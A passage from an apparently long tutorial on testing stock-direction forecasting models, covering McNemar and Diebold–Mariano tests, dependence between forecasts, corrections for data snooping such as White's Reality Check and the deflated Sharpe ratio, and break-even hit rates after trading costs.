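which here is 20/√200 = 1.41. Equally good methods would produce a split at least this favourable to the model about 9% of the time, so the lead of two percentage points is not significant.

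The same lead would be much stronger evidence if the methods had differed on only 50 days, with the model right on 35 of them. The probability would then be about 0.3%. Two hit rates are therefore not enough to compare two models, and a paper also has to report b and c or the forecasts themselves.

The comparison between Huang and colleagues' support vector machine and neural network is an exception, because a one-week lead can never be significant. The one-sided p-value is exactly 50%, however many weeks the two methods differed on. The support vector machine led linear discriminant analysis by six weeks, and the p-value for that lead depends on how many weeks they differed on. If they differed in six weeks and the support vector machine was right in all of them, the p-value is 1.6%. If they differed in 16 weeks and it was right in 11, the p-value is 10.5%.

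A model and the always-up baseline differ only on days when the model forecasts a fall, so the model beats the baseline only if more than half of those forecasts are right. The model with the 55% hit rate in the Pesaran–Timmermann example was right on 25 of its 50 forecasts of a fall, so it equalled always-up. LightGBM was right on 317 of 632, which gives a McNemar statistic of 0.08, although its Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is 3.0.

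The test needs more days of data when the model's and the baseline's forecasts differ more often. If the model's true hit rate is two percentage points higher than the baseline's, the researcher needs about 1,500 days for 80% power when the forecasts differ on 10% of days, and about 4,600 when they differ on 30%. Kim's study of the Korean index also used McNemar's test, but to compare several models, which raises the problem of multiple testing, covered in the next section.

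### Comparing average loss

McNemar's test treats every miss alike. If the researcher wants to compare the sizes of errors, or the quality of probability forecasts, the usual choice is the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It starts with a loss for each forecast, such as the squared error. Let dₜ be the baseline's loss on day t minus the model's, so that a positive value favours the model. The statistic is the average of dₜ divided by its standard error:

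DM = d̄ / √(L/N)

L = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of dₜ, γₖ is the covariance between values of dₜ k days apart, and h is the forecast horizon in days. For one-day forecasts, L is usually γ₀. The statistic is compared with a normal distribution, as before.

The Brier score is a common loss for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with a rise counted as 1 and a fall as 0. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of a rise and the baseline always gives the base rate of 53%. If the price rises, the model's loss is 0.160 and the baseline's is 0.221, a difference of 0.061 in the model's favor. If the price falls, the losses are 0.360 and 0.281, a difference of 0.079 in the baseline's favor. On such days, the model does better on average only if the true probability of a rise is above 56.5%. McNemar's test would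 exclude these days because both methods forecast a rise.

The Diebold–Mariano test is almost the same as McNemar's if the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. In the example with 1,000 days, both statistics are 1.41 or 1.42. If the loss is the squared error of a price forecast, a significant result is not evidence of skill at direction, because a forecast can have smaller price errors and still get every direction wrong, as in Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis's example in the first section.

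The test can miss a small but real improvement when the baseline is a special case of the model. For example, always forecasting the base rate is the same as using a logistic regression with all its weights set to zero. If the true weights are zero, the regression still estimates them from noisy data, which tends to make its loss slightly higher than the baseline's. The test statistic then no longer follows the normal distribution that the test assumes.

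### When forecasts are not independent

All the p-values and intervals so far assume that each forecast's success is independent of the others'. For one index and one-day labels, this assumption is often more reasonable than it looks. If each day's direction were an independent coin flip, the hits would be independent too, even if the model predicted a rise every day for months, because it makes each forecast before the flip.

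The problem comes when conditions persist. Suppose an index rises on 60% of days in good years and 45% in bad ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely and come in random order. Always-up's hits within the same year then have a correlation of only 0.023, but each year contains about 250 of them. If forecasts come in groups of m, and hits in the same group have an average correlation r, then N forecasts are worth roughly

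N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten years of daily forecasts, 2,500 in all, are worth only about 380 for estimating the rule's long-run hit rate. A weak correlation that lasts a long time can matter more than a strong one that disappears in a few days. Overlapping labels, which the last section covered, are another source of dependence.

The same formula applies when a study pools many shares. Suppose a model predicts that 500 shares will all rise on the same day, and the shares' returns have an average correlation of 0.3. If returns are normal with zero mean, the correlation between two hits is (2/π) × arcsin(0.3), or 0.19. The 500 forecasts then count as about five independent ones. Adding another 500 shares would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts cannot exceed 1/0.19.

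This is the worst case. If the model predicts that half the shares will rise and half will fall, a general rise in the market makes some forecasts right and others wrong, which cancels out much of the dependence. Some usually remains, because models tend to make the same forecast for similar companies. For example, if a model predicts a fall for every bank, one piece of news about interest rates can make all those forecasts right or wrong together.

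Xu and Cohen tested StockNet on 3,720 cases from about 64 trading days, or 58 a day, and reported a hit rate of 58.23%. The 95% margin would be 1.6 percentage points in either direction if the cases were independent, but 4.1 points if hits on the same day had a correlation of 0.1. Even with the wider margin, the whole range would be above 50%, but a rival model that scored 60% on the same data might not be any better.

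### The block bootstrap

A researcher can estimate the effect of dependence from the data instead of assuming a correlation. One method is the block bootstrap, which creates many artificial test periods by drawing stretches of the real one. For a comparison over 1,000 days, it works like this:

1. For each day, subtract the baseline's hit rate from the model's. With one share, the result is +1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the baseline was right, and 0 otherwise. With many shares, use the averages over all shares on that day.
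2. Choose a block length, say 20 days.
3. Draw 50 blocks at random from the series, allowing repeats, and join them into a new series of 1,000 days.
4. Calculate the average difference in the new series.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval for the model's lead.

The blocks keep neighbouring days together, so the resampled series preserve most of the real dependence over periods shorter than a block. Averaging over all shares before drawing the blocks also preserves the dependence between shares on the same day. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws single forecasts, would lose both kinds of dependence and give an interval that is too narrow.

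In the McNemar example, the model led by two points. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8. If the bootstrap gave a standard error of 1.8 points, the interval would widen to about −1.5 to 5.5.

The block length is a compromise because five-day blocks would miss the effect of good and bad years described above, while one-year blocks would leave only four in the whole test, too few to resample. Reporting results for several lengths, such as 5, 20 and 60 days, is sensible. No resampling method can correct for a test period that contains only one kind of market.

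### How many observations are there in 3.34 million predictions?

Bai and Pukthuanthong (2020), in *Machine Learning Classification Methods and Portfolio Allocation*, applied binomial tests to an unusually large sample of 3,342,486 monthly predictions for 26,302 American shares from 1963 to 2019. Each month they ranked all the shares by return and divided them into ten nearly equal groups. Their 22 neural-network and tree models forecast which group a share would be in the following month, not whether it would rise or fall. A share can be in the top group and still have lost money if most others lost more.

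The models were right 15.0% to 15.8% of the time. Bai and Pukthuanthong compared these hit rates with two baselines rather than the 10% expected by chance. Always naming the most common group would have scored 10.2%, and assuming that each share would stay in its current group would have scored 11.7%. The p-values for all 22 models rounded to 0.000 against both baselines.

The tests treat each prediction as an independent trial and don't adjust for shares that move together. On that assumption, an accuracy of 15.8% has a standard error of only 0.02 percentage points. But the sample averages about 4,887 shares a month over 684 months, and shares in the same month are exposed to the same events. If different months are independent, the true number of independent observations is between 684 and 3.34 million.

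One way to find out where is to calculate the accuracy separately for each month. If the predictions were independent, monthly accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the actual standard deviation were 3 points, the standard error of the overall accuracy would be 3/√684, or 0.11 points, which is nearly six times the binomial figure. The 3.34 million predictions would then carry about as much information as 100,000 independent ones.

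The main result holds even under the most pessimistic assumption, that in each month either every prediction is right or every prediction is wrong. There are then effectively only 684 observations, and the standard error is 1.4 points. The weakest model's 15.0% is still 2.4 standard errors above the 11.7% baseline, treating that baseline as a fixed number. The binomial test greatly exaggerates the precision of these results, but dependence between shares cannot plausibly explain the whole lead. Dependence matters much more for small differences, such as those between the 22 models.

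The lead is harder to interpret, because a model can do well at this task by predicting volatility. Of the shares in the bottom group in one month, 17.4% were in the bottom group again the next month, and 17.8% were in the top group. Shares from the middle groups reached either extreme only about 7% to 8% of the time. Volatile shares tend to land in the top or bottom group, so identifying them helps a model even if it can't predict which way they will go.

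Bai and Pukthuanthong's table of these movements also suggests a stronger baseline. A rule that forecasts the group that most often follows a share's current one would have been right about 12.7% of the time, about one percentage point better than assuming no change. That figure is slightly too high because the rule's forecasts are chosen using the whole sample. The models still beat it, but the accuracy test alone cannot separate information about direction from information about volatility. The models' features included measures of volatility, and Bai and Pukthuanthong found that the best tree model was more accurate for shares with volatile returns. Their simulated portfolios, which bought shares forecast for the top group and sold short those forecast for the bottom one, suggest that the models also had some information about direction.

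The predictions for 1992 to 2019 came from models trained on earlier data, but those for 1963 to 1991 came from models trained on data from 1992 to 2019. Bai and Pukthuanthong defend training on later data as a test of whether the same relations hold in any period. But the results for the earlier period don't show what an investor could have predicted in 1970, and no p-value corrects for that.

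## Correcting for the number of models tried

The p-values in the previous section apply to one model tested once. If a researcher tests 20 useless models at the 5% level, on average one gets a significant result, and a paper that reports only that one gives a false impression of skill. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares this to a newsletter fraud. The fraudster sends free forecasts to many people, telling half that the market will rise next week and half that it will fall. Only those who received the correct forecast get the next issue, and the fraudster splits them in half again. If 10,000 people receive the first issue, about 156 will see six correct forecasts in a row, and some may pay for the seventh.

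The same effect raises the best hit rate in a search. If m useless models make independent forecasts for N days, the best of them has an expected hit rate of about

50% + E(m) × 50/√N percentage points

where E(m) is the expected largest value among m draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 models, 2.04 for 30, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Over 250 days, the best of 100 coin-flippers would therefore average 57.9%.

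### Thirty settings on one Korean test set

A much-cited early study shows how to apply this formula and what it leaves out. In *Financial time series forecasting using support vector machines*, Kim (2003) predicted whether the Korean index KOSPI would close higher or lower the next day. Kim used twelve technical indicators, calculated up to the current close, and data from January 1989 to December 1998. Kim tried six values of the penalty C and five of the kernel setting σ², where a small σ² allows a more intricate boundary. Kim scored all 30 combinations on the same 581 test days and reported the best one as the support vector machine's result.

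| σ² | Training hit rates | Test hit rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% to 100% | 50.1% to 52.5% |
| 25 | 59.0% to 65.7% | 54.9% to 57.8% |
| 50 | 58.3% to 62.3% | 55.4% to 57.7% |
| 75 | 58.1% to 60.5% | 55.6% to 57.3% |
| 100 | 57.3% to 60.1% | 54.6% to 56.6% |

The best setting, with σ² = 25 and C = 78, predicted the direction correctly on 336 test days, or 57.83%. Kim could not have found it from the training results, because three other settings got every training day right and all scored below 51% on the test. Choosing well required data from outside the training set, but a validation set would have been enough. Kim reports 2,347 training days in the text, but the results table includes only 1,637. Kim does not explain the other 710, which would have made a large validation set.

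Picking the best of 30 settings does not by itself explain the 57.83% hit rate. The best of 30 independent coin-flippers would average about 54.2% over 581 days, and would reach 57.83% (336 hits) only about 0.3% of the time. Roughly 7,000 coin-flippers would be needed for the best to average 57.8%. The 30 settings also averaged 55.2%, so even one picked at random would probably have beaten 50%.

A coin flip is too weak a baseline, however, and Kim reported neither the base rate nor the persistence rule's score. The index was on average slightly lower than four days earlier, so the majority-class baseline may have been to forecast a fall every day. The persistence rule's score depends on the correlation between successive daily returns, which Kim did not report either. The formula in the section on baselines gives the rule's expected score for a range of correlations.

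| Correlation between successive returns | Expected hit rate of persistence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.6% |
| 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 0.15 | 54.8% |
| 0.20 | 56.4% |
| 0.24 | 57.7% |

A positive correlation is plausible for this index. If some shares trade rarely, their closing prices are out of date, and the index reflects part of the day's news a day late. The Korean exchange also limited how far a share's price could move in one day, which can spread a large move over two. A support vector machine could easily learn such a pattern from Kim's indicators, since several compare the latest close with recent prices.

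Persistence and selection could together produce the result even if neither could alone. Suppose the correlation was 0.10 and every setting had a true hit rate of 53.2%. The best of 30 independent forecasters would then average 57.4%, and would reach 336 hits about one time in three. Kim's settings were not independent, so selection would have added less. But similar settings tend to be right or wrong on the same days, so their average could also be high by chance, and at 55.2% it is only about one standard error above 53.2%. Scoring the persistence rule on the same 581 days would do much to settle whether persistence and selection explain the result.

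Selection also affected the comparisons between methods. Kim compared the support vector machine with a neural network (McNemar's test, p = 0.200) and with case-based reasoning, a nearest-neighbour method (p = 0.031). If Kim used the usual continuity correction, the published statistics imply that the support vector machine and the network differed on 176 days, and that the support vector machine was right on 97 of them. The support vector machine and case-based reasoning differed on 234 days, and the support vector machine was right on 134.

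Those p-values treat the winning setting as if Kim had chosen it in advance. The average support vector machine setting got about 321 days right, compared with 318 for the best network and 302 for case-based reasoning. If the lead over case-based reasoning were 19 days and the two models still disagreed on 234 days, the p-value would be about 0.24. The search also gave the support vector machine far more chances to score well by luck, because nine network settings produced only three different test hit rates and five versions of case-based reasoning all produced the same one.

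### Keeping one test set closed

Researchers have five main remedies, which differ in the records they require.

| Remedy | What the researcher supplies | What it assumes about unrecorded trials |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched final test set | One chosen model and unused data | None of them used the test set |
| Reality Check | Every model's daily scores, and the baseline's | There were none |
| Test for superior predictive ability | The same | There were none |
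| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The chosen strategy's returns, the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios | The count includes them, and the recorded spread is typical of them |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Every version's daily returns | There were none |

The simplest remedy is to tune inside the training window, write down the chosen model, the baseline and the significance test, and then use the final test set once. It doesn't matter whether the researcher tried 30 models or 30,000 beforehand, because none were chosen using the final data. If the result is disappointing and the researcher changes the model and tests it again, that is a second trial on a test set that has already been used.

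Dehkordi and colleagues enforced this rule with software that kept the outcomes for January to July 2026 locked until they had fixed their analysis plan. In the two validation quarters, their fine-tuned model's forecasts had average daily correlations of 0.055 and 0.065 with the outcomes. In the locked period, the average fell to 0.020, which was not clearly different from zero. They also searched the validation quarters for conditions under which trading looked profitable. Some of these conditions produced Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, but they failed on the 2026 data too.

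Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) warn in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that holding out data tends to be unreliable for backtests, which are simulations of a trading strategy on past prices. One reason is that researchers know their market history. Anyone who designs a model today and tests it on 2020 already knows that prices crashed and recovered that year, and may choose features accordingly.

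### White's Reality Check

If the researcher has already scored many models on the test set, White's method estimates how good the best of them would look by luck. For direction forecasts, it works like this:

1. Choose a baseline and score each model against it every day with +1, −1 or 0, as in the block bootstrap in the previous section.
2. Average these scores for each model, and note the largest average. This is the best model's lead.
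3. Draw blocks of days at random to build an artificial test period, using the same days for every model.
4. Calculate each model's average in the artificial period, subtract its average in the real one, and note the largest difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest difference is at least as big as the lead from step 2.

The subtraction in step 4 removes each model's actual lead or deficit, so only luck remains. Using the same days for every model preserves the correlations between models. Two nearly identical models have nearly identical luck, so the second adds little to the largest difference. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of models (the Bonferroni correction) doesn't account for these correlations and can be far too strict.

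White applied the method to the daily direction of the S&P 500. He defined 29 indicators based on past prices and fitted a linear model for every possible set of three, which made 3,654 models. The baseline forecast came from the average past return. Over 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best model was right 54.7% of the time and the baseline 50.8%. The best model's p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested as if it were the only model, but 0.204 under the Reality Check. Its lead of 3.9 percentage points was therefore not unusual for a search of this size.

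These two p-values also indicate how much the models overlapped. With k independent models, the corrected p-value would be 1 − (1 − 0.0036)ᵏ, which equals 0.204 when k is about 63. The 3,654 models were therefore equivalent to only about 63 independent models.

If the researcher leaves out models that were tried and discarded, the corrected p-value is too low. White pointed out that several researchers can combine their searches without revealing their models, provided they agree on the baseline and the randomly drawn days. Each then passes on the best lead and the largest difference in each artificial period so far, which comes to 501 numbers for 500 repetitions.

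### Hansen's test for superior predictive ability

Hansen (2003) points out in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* that the Reality Check can miss a good model when poor and irrelevant ones are added to the search. Suppose model A leads the baseline by 2 points with a standard error of 0.8, and model B trails it by 9 points with a standard error of 3. Step 4 removes B's deficit but keeps its large random variation. If the two models' random variations are independent, B exceeds A's 2-point lead in about 25% of the artificial periods, and the p-value rises from 0.6% to about 26%.

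Hansen's test for superior predictive ability changes the Reality Check in two ways. It divides each model's lead by its standard error, so that erratic models no longer dominate. It also keeps the deficit of any model that did much worse than the baseline, so such models rarely produce the largest value. In the version Hansen published in 2005, "much worse" means at least √(2 ln ln N) standard errors below the baseline, or about 1.9 for N = 758 days. Model B is three standard errors below, so A's p-value returns to about 0.6%. Hansen advised against using the Reality Check in its original form. Like the Reality Check, his test needs a complete record of the models tried.

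### The deflated Sharpe ratio

For a trading strategy, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that needs only summary figures for the discarded trials. The first step is to calculate the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of N strategies with no skill:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The second step is to compare the chosen strategy's ratio, SR, with that figure:

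DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) × SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, such as per day. The skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ account for lopsided returns and fat tails. The result works like one minus a p-value, so researchers usually look for 0.95 or more.

Suppose a strategy has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,000 trading days, and its returns are normally distributed. Tested alone against zero, it scores 0.999. Now suppose it was the best of 50 trials whose yearly ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5. The best ratio expected from luck alone is then 1.14, and the strategy's deflated score is 0.76. If the researcher forgets 45 of the trials and enters N = 5, the score is 0.96 and the strategy passes.

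*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) covers 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated score of 0.423, which is no better than the best result expected from 901 rules without skill.

Because so much depends on N, some researchers now log their trials automatically. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes N and V from a ledger of every distinct strategy the search evaluated, instead of estimating them afterwards. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) calculates V from the only seven variants that could be rerun, although the documented trials had also varied other parts of the strategy. It calls the result an approximation. When the trial history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports ordinary performance figures and limits its conclusions to the strategies in the study, which seems more honest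 than guessing N.

Counting every setting can also be too harsh when many are nearly the same, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the number of independent trials. Small errors in the count matter less in a long search. Dehkordi and colleagues calculated their correction with both 545 and 1,620 trials, and roughly tripling the count raises SR₀ by only about 10%.

Another limitation of the deflated Sharpe ratio is that its null hypothesis is a true Sharpe ratio of zero, which a strategy that mostly holds shares can exceed without any skill at forecasting direction. A researcher can address this by calculating the ratio from returns in excess of buy-and-hold.

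### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues' method evaluates how a researcher chooses a strategy, not the strategy itself. It starts with a table of daily returns, with one column for each version tried.

1. Cut the table into an even number of equal periods. The software function fynance's *pbo* uses 16 by default.
2. Take half of the periods as the selection half and the rest as the test half. With 16 periods, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
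3. For each way, find the version with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half, and see how it ranks among all versions in the test half.
4. Calculate how often the selected version ranks in the bottom half of the test ranking. That share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

If the versions differ only by luck, the result should be around 50%, because past performance doesn't predict which version will do best next. A result near zero means versions that did well tend to keep doing well relative to the others.

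A low probability of overfitting does not show that any version beats a baseline. In Kim's study, the settings with σ² = 1 were clearly worse than the rest. A search that reliably avoided them could have a low probability of overfitting even if the models with the best settings had only learned persistence. Leaving failed versions out of the table also changes the ranking, so this method needs complete records too.

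### Seventy ways to trade one fund

*Technical analysis with machine learning classification algorithms* (Chu, 2023) extended the Reality Check to trading methods based on machine-learning direction forecasts. Chu used daily data on SPY from March 2011 to July 2022, and retuned and retrained the models on the previous 1,000 days for each of 1,818 one-day forecasts, starting in April 2015. The features were financial variables, technical indicators and, in one of two versions, chart patterns that traders look for. The strategy held SPY when the predicted probability of a rise was above 50%, and cash otherwise.

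Chu compared 70 methods, which combined five versions of the penalty that LightGBM minimises in training, seven tuning scores and two sets of features. Chu tested each method against the null hypothesis that it did at least as well as the other 69, so a low p-value is evidence against the method. Of the ten methods tuned on how closely a strategy's profits follow those of a perfect forecaster, five had p-values above 10%. So did four of the ten tuned on the Sharpe ratio, and about two of the ten for most other scores. About 20 of the 70 methods therefore remained possible winners. Chu concluded that tuning on the perfect-forecaster score or the Sharpe ratio tended to give higher returns.

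This is a sound way to compare methods with each other, but the hypothesis does not involve buy-and-hold, so we cannot tell from these p-values whether the best method beat it. To compare the methods with buy-and-hold, Chu divided the data into 1,718 overlapping sessions of 100 days. At low trading costs, the better methods earned more than buy-and-hold in slightly over half of the sessions at best. Consecutive sessions share 99 of their 100 days, and only 18 sessions fit in the whole period without overlapping. Most of the extra return came in periods of high volatility, particularly in sessions that ended between February and June 2020, so one market crash could account for much of the advantage.

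### Do strict corrections hide weak effects?

Some researchers object that these corrections reject weak but real effects along with false ones. The objection has some merit because plausible edges in direction forecasting are small. On Kim's 581 days, a single model needs a hit rate of 53.4% to beat a coin flip at the 5% level, and a model with a true hit rate of 55% reaches that threshold 78% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 30 models raises the threshold to 56.1%, which the same model reaches only 30% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 1,420 days of data with the correction, compared with 620 without it.

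*Alpha-R1* (2025), which uses a language model to select trading signals, makes a similar argument. It attributes its deflated Sharpe ratios below 0.95 to a one-year test and a deliberately high count of trials, and relies on other tests instead. The arithmetic supports that explanation. If a researcher tries 100 strategies over one year and their Sharpe ratios vary as much as luck alone would make them, the best strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 for its deflated ratio to reach 0.95. Very few real strategies could do that, so one year of data can hardly show whether the best result reflects more than luck.

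White argued that a real effect can still be detected after a search over many models, because the p-value of a truly better model falls towards zero as the test period grows. In his search, the corrected p-value dropped whenever a better model appeared. It then rose slowly, and sometimes stayed flat, as he added more models, because their forecasts were similar to earlier ones. Hansen's test also recovers some of the lost power. But the best way to keep a weak effect detectable is to select one model before looking at the test data, because a single planned test needs no correction.

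### Searches spread over a whole literature

None of these methods can correct for trials that other people ran and never published. Suppose 100 research groups each test one useless model on the same index data, and each reports its p-value honestly. About five will find a result that is significant at the 5% level, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) explains that comparing new models with a benchmark one after another will eventually favour one by chance. If journals prefer positive results, readers see the five successes and few of the 95 failures.

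One way to correct for the search is to account for the models that earlier investors and researchers might have tried. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, did this by applying the Reality Check to a large collection of simple trading rules based on past prices. In the most recent decade of their data, 1987 to 1996, the best rule did not significantly beat the benchmark. This approach is harder to use for machine learning, because nobody can list all the features, architectures and settings that other groups have tried.

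The evidence on published predictors of share returns is mixed. Dehkordi and colleagues cite research in which many predictors failed to replicate or did not survive corrections for multiple testing. They also cite Jensen and colleagues (2023), who found that most replicate when the evidence is pooled properly. Returns to these predictors tend to shrink after publication. This could be because researchers selected predictors that had done well by chance, or because traders acted on the published findings.

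Preregistration addresses part of the problem. Before seeing the outcomes, the researcher publishes or seals a plan stating the label, model, baseline and test. Dehkordi and colleagues recorded a cryptographic hash of their plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, and logged every later deviation with its date. None of their five main hypotheses held up, and they reported all five results. Without a registered plan, they could easily have published the promising validation figures instead.

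A plan does not show how many other groups ran similar tests. It also offers less protection when the outcomes are already public, since the researcher may know roughly how the period turned out. It works best for data that do not exist yet. In October 2026, Dehkordi and colleagues registered a further test on news published after the release of their models. However, waiting for enough new data can take years when the edge is small.

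## Turning a hit rate into profit after trading costs

The break-even hit rate is the hit rate at which the expected gains from trading on a model's forecasts just cover the trading costs. It depends on the average size of the price moves and on the round-trip cost, which is the cost of opening and closing a position as a percentage of its value.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a trader buys a share whenever the model forecasts a rise and sells it short whenever the model forecasts a fall. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, so the position gains when the price falls. Let H be the hit rate, m the average move ignoring its sign, and c the round-trip cost. If hits are unrelated to the size of the moves, a correct forecast earns m on average and a wrong one loses m. The expected net gain per trade is

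H × m − (1 − H) × m − c = (2H − 1)m − c

Setting this to zero gives the break-even hit rate:

H = 1/2 + c/(2m)

For a share that moves by 0.7% a day on average, the break-even hit rate is 53.6% at a trading cost of 0.05% and 57.1% at a cost of 0.10%. Even the lower rate requires an edge of 3.6 percentage points over 50%, more than the two or three points that seem plausible for daily forecasts.

Holding each position for longer lowers the break-even hit rate, because the average price move grows roughly with the square root of time while the cost per trade stays the same. The table shows the break-even hit rate for several trading costs.

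| Holding period | Average move | Cost 0.02% | Cost 0.05% | Cost 0.10% | Cost 0.20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.70% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| 5 days | 1.57% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| 20 days | 3.13% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

A longer period, however, makes the edge very hard to prove. Detecting a true hit rate of 52% takes about 3,900 forecasts, which for one share would span about 300 years of separate twenty-day periods.

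### Right on small moves, wrong on large ones

If hits are related to the size of the moves, the expected net gain is

H × (average move when right) − (1 − H) × (average move when wrong) − c

The three invented models below trade the same share, with an average move of 0.70% and a round-trip cost of 0.10%.

| Hit rate | Average move when right | Average move when wrong | Gain per trade before costs | Gain after costs |
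|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50% | 1.00% | −0.10% | −0.20% |
| 54% | 0.70% | 0.70% | +0.06% | −0.04% |
| 45% | 0.94% | 0.50% | +0.15% | +0.05% |

The model with the highest hit rate loses the most. A model that always bets on a small recovery after a fall could have this record, because it would be right on most quiet days and wrong when the fall turns into a crash. A model that follows trends could have the opposite record, with many small losses and a few large gains.

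The relation can also favour an ordinary model. If forecasts and returns jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, hits are more common on days with large moves, and the expected gain before costs is ρm. For small edges this is almost 1.6 times the gain from the simple formula. The break-even hit rate becomes

H = 1/2 + arcsin(c/m)/π

which is 52.3% for a cost of 0.05% and 54.6% for 0.10%. The simple formula is therefore a rough guide, and a study that claims profit should calculate it from the individual trades.

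A model still doesn't have to forecast the size of the moves. Quantpedia's *Is Machine Learning Better in Prediction of Direction or Value?* summarises a paper by Zhao, Cheng and Shang in which models that forecast only the direction of excess returns did better than models that forecast their value, particularly after costs.

### Turnover

The trader pays only when the position changes. If the model forecasts a rise on three days in a row, a trader using a close-to-close label can buy once and keep the share. Suppose the trader is always either long (owning the share) or short, and switches on a fraction u of days. Each switch closes one position and opens another, which costs c, so the break-even hit rate falls to

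H = 1/2 + uc/(2m)

If each switch costs 0.10% and the average daily move is 0.7%, the trader needs a hit rate of 53.6% to break even when switching on half of all days, but only 50.7% when switching on a tenth of them. A trader using an open-to-close forecast can't reduce costs this way, because they have to sell every afternoon.

A trader can also skip weak forecasts. Suppose the normal model again has ρ = 0.1 and a hit rate of 53.2%, and each one-day trade costs 0.10%. Trading every day gains an average of 0.07% per trade before costs and loses 0.03% after costs. Trading only when the predicted move is larger than 0.10% leaves about a quarter of the days, with an average net gain of 0.04% per trade. This approach requires a model that predicts the size of the move reasonably well, and the researcher has to fix the threshold before the test.

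The threshold can be lower when a forecast stays useful for several days. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) derives the best threshold for a signal that gradually fades. When the signal is weak compared with the cost, the threshold is the cost of trading one unit multiplied by the rate of fading. With a one-way cost of 0.05% and a signal that loses a tenth of its strength each day, a predicted move of 0.005% for the next day is enough to justify a trade, because the predicted moves for that day and all later days add up to about 0.05%. For stronger signals, the best threshold is higher than this rule gives, because the signal may soon change sign and the trader would then have to pay again.

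### What a trade costs

The spread is the gap between the bid, the highest price a buyer is offering, and the ask, the lowest price a seller is offering. A trader who buys at the ask and later sells at the bid pays the whole spread in one round trip. The median spread of an S&P 500 share was 0.064% in April 2026, down from 0.077% in March, according to the trading firm Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026). For the smaller companies in the Russell 2000 index, it was 0.214% in April. These figures exclude the first and last half-hour of trading, when many daily strategies would trade. Traders can avoid the spread by using the opening or closing auction, where all orders execute at one price, but a large order can still move that price.

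Commission is the broker's fee. Slippage is the difference between the price when the trader decides to trade and the price the trader gets, for example because the share moves while the order is on its way. Interactive Brokers' *Dedicated to Best Price Execution* (2026) combines these costs by comparing clients' trades with each share's volume-weighted average price for the day, then adding commissions and regulatory fees. On this measure, a trade cost 0.030% of its value in May 2026 and 0.022% over the previous 12 months. A round trip (buying and selling) takes two trades, so it costs twice as much. For 2025, Interactive Brokers reported 0.010% per trade for commissions and fees and 0.016% for execution. The broker benefits from reporting low figures, and the day's average price may differ from the price at the moment of decision, which is the one that matters to a forecaster.

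The next table uses the simple formula to convert these costs into break-even hit rates for two shares, one that moves by 0.7% a day and one that moves by 1.2%.

| Cost measure | Round-trip cost | Break-even at 0.7% | Break-even at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, 12-month average | 0.044% | 53.1% | 51.8% |
| Interactive Brokers, May 2026 | 0.060% | 54.3% | 52.5% |
| Virtu, median S&P 500 spread | 0.064% | 54.6% | 52.7% |
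| Virtu, median Russell 2000 spread | 0.214% | 65.3% | 58.9% |

Market impact is the price change that the trader's own order causes. Interactive Brokers' clients traded about $23,000 at a time, so their costs include little of it. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* gives a stylised formula for the cost of a position worth q dollars:

C(q) = (s/2)|q| + η|q|^(1+δ) + λq²

Here s is the spread, η and λ set the strength of the impact, and δ is above 0 and at most 1. The spread term grows in proportion to the size of the order, and the other two terms grow faster. If δ is 1/2 and λ is zero, an order four times as large has twice the impact per dollar. The break-even hit rate therefore rises with the amount of money invested, and a strategy that works with $20,000 may fail with $20 million. Order size also makes brokers' figures hard to compare. CFA Institute, an association of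 investment professionals, warns against judging the execution of a 3,000-share order by that of a 100-share order, because size alone adds to the cost.

Short sellers also pay a fee to borrow the shares, and they owe the lender any dividends. A fee of 3% a year, for example, would cost about 0.01% of the position's value over one day and 0.24% over twenty trading days. Large, widely held shares are usually cheap to borrow, but fees can rise sharply when many traders want to short the same company.

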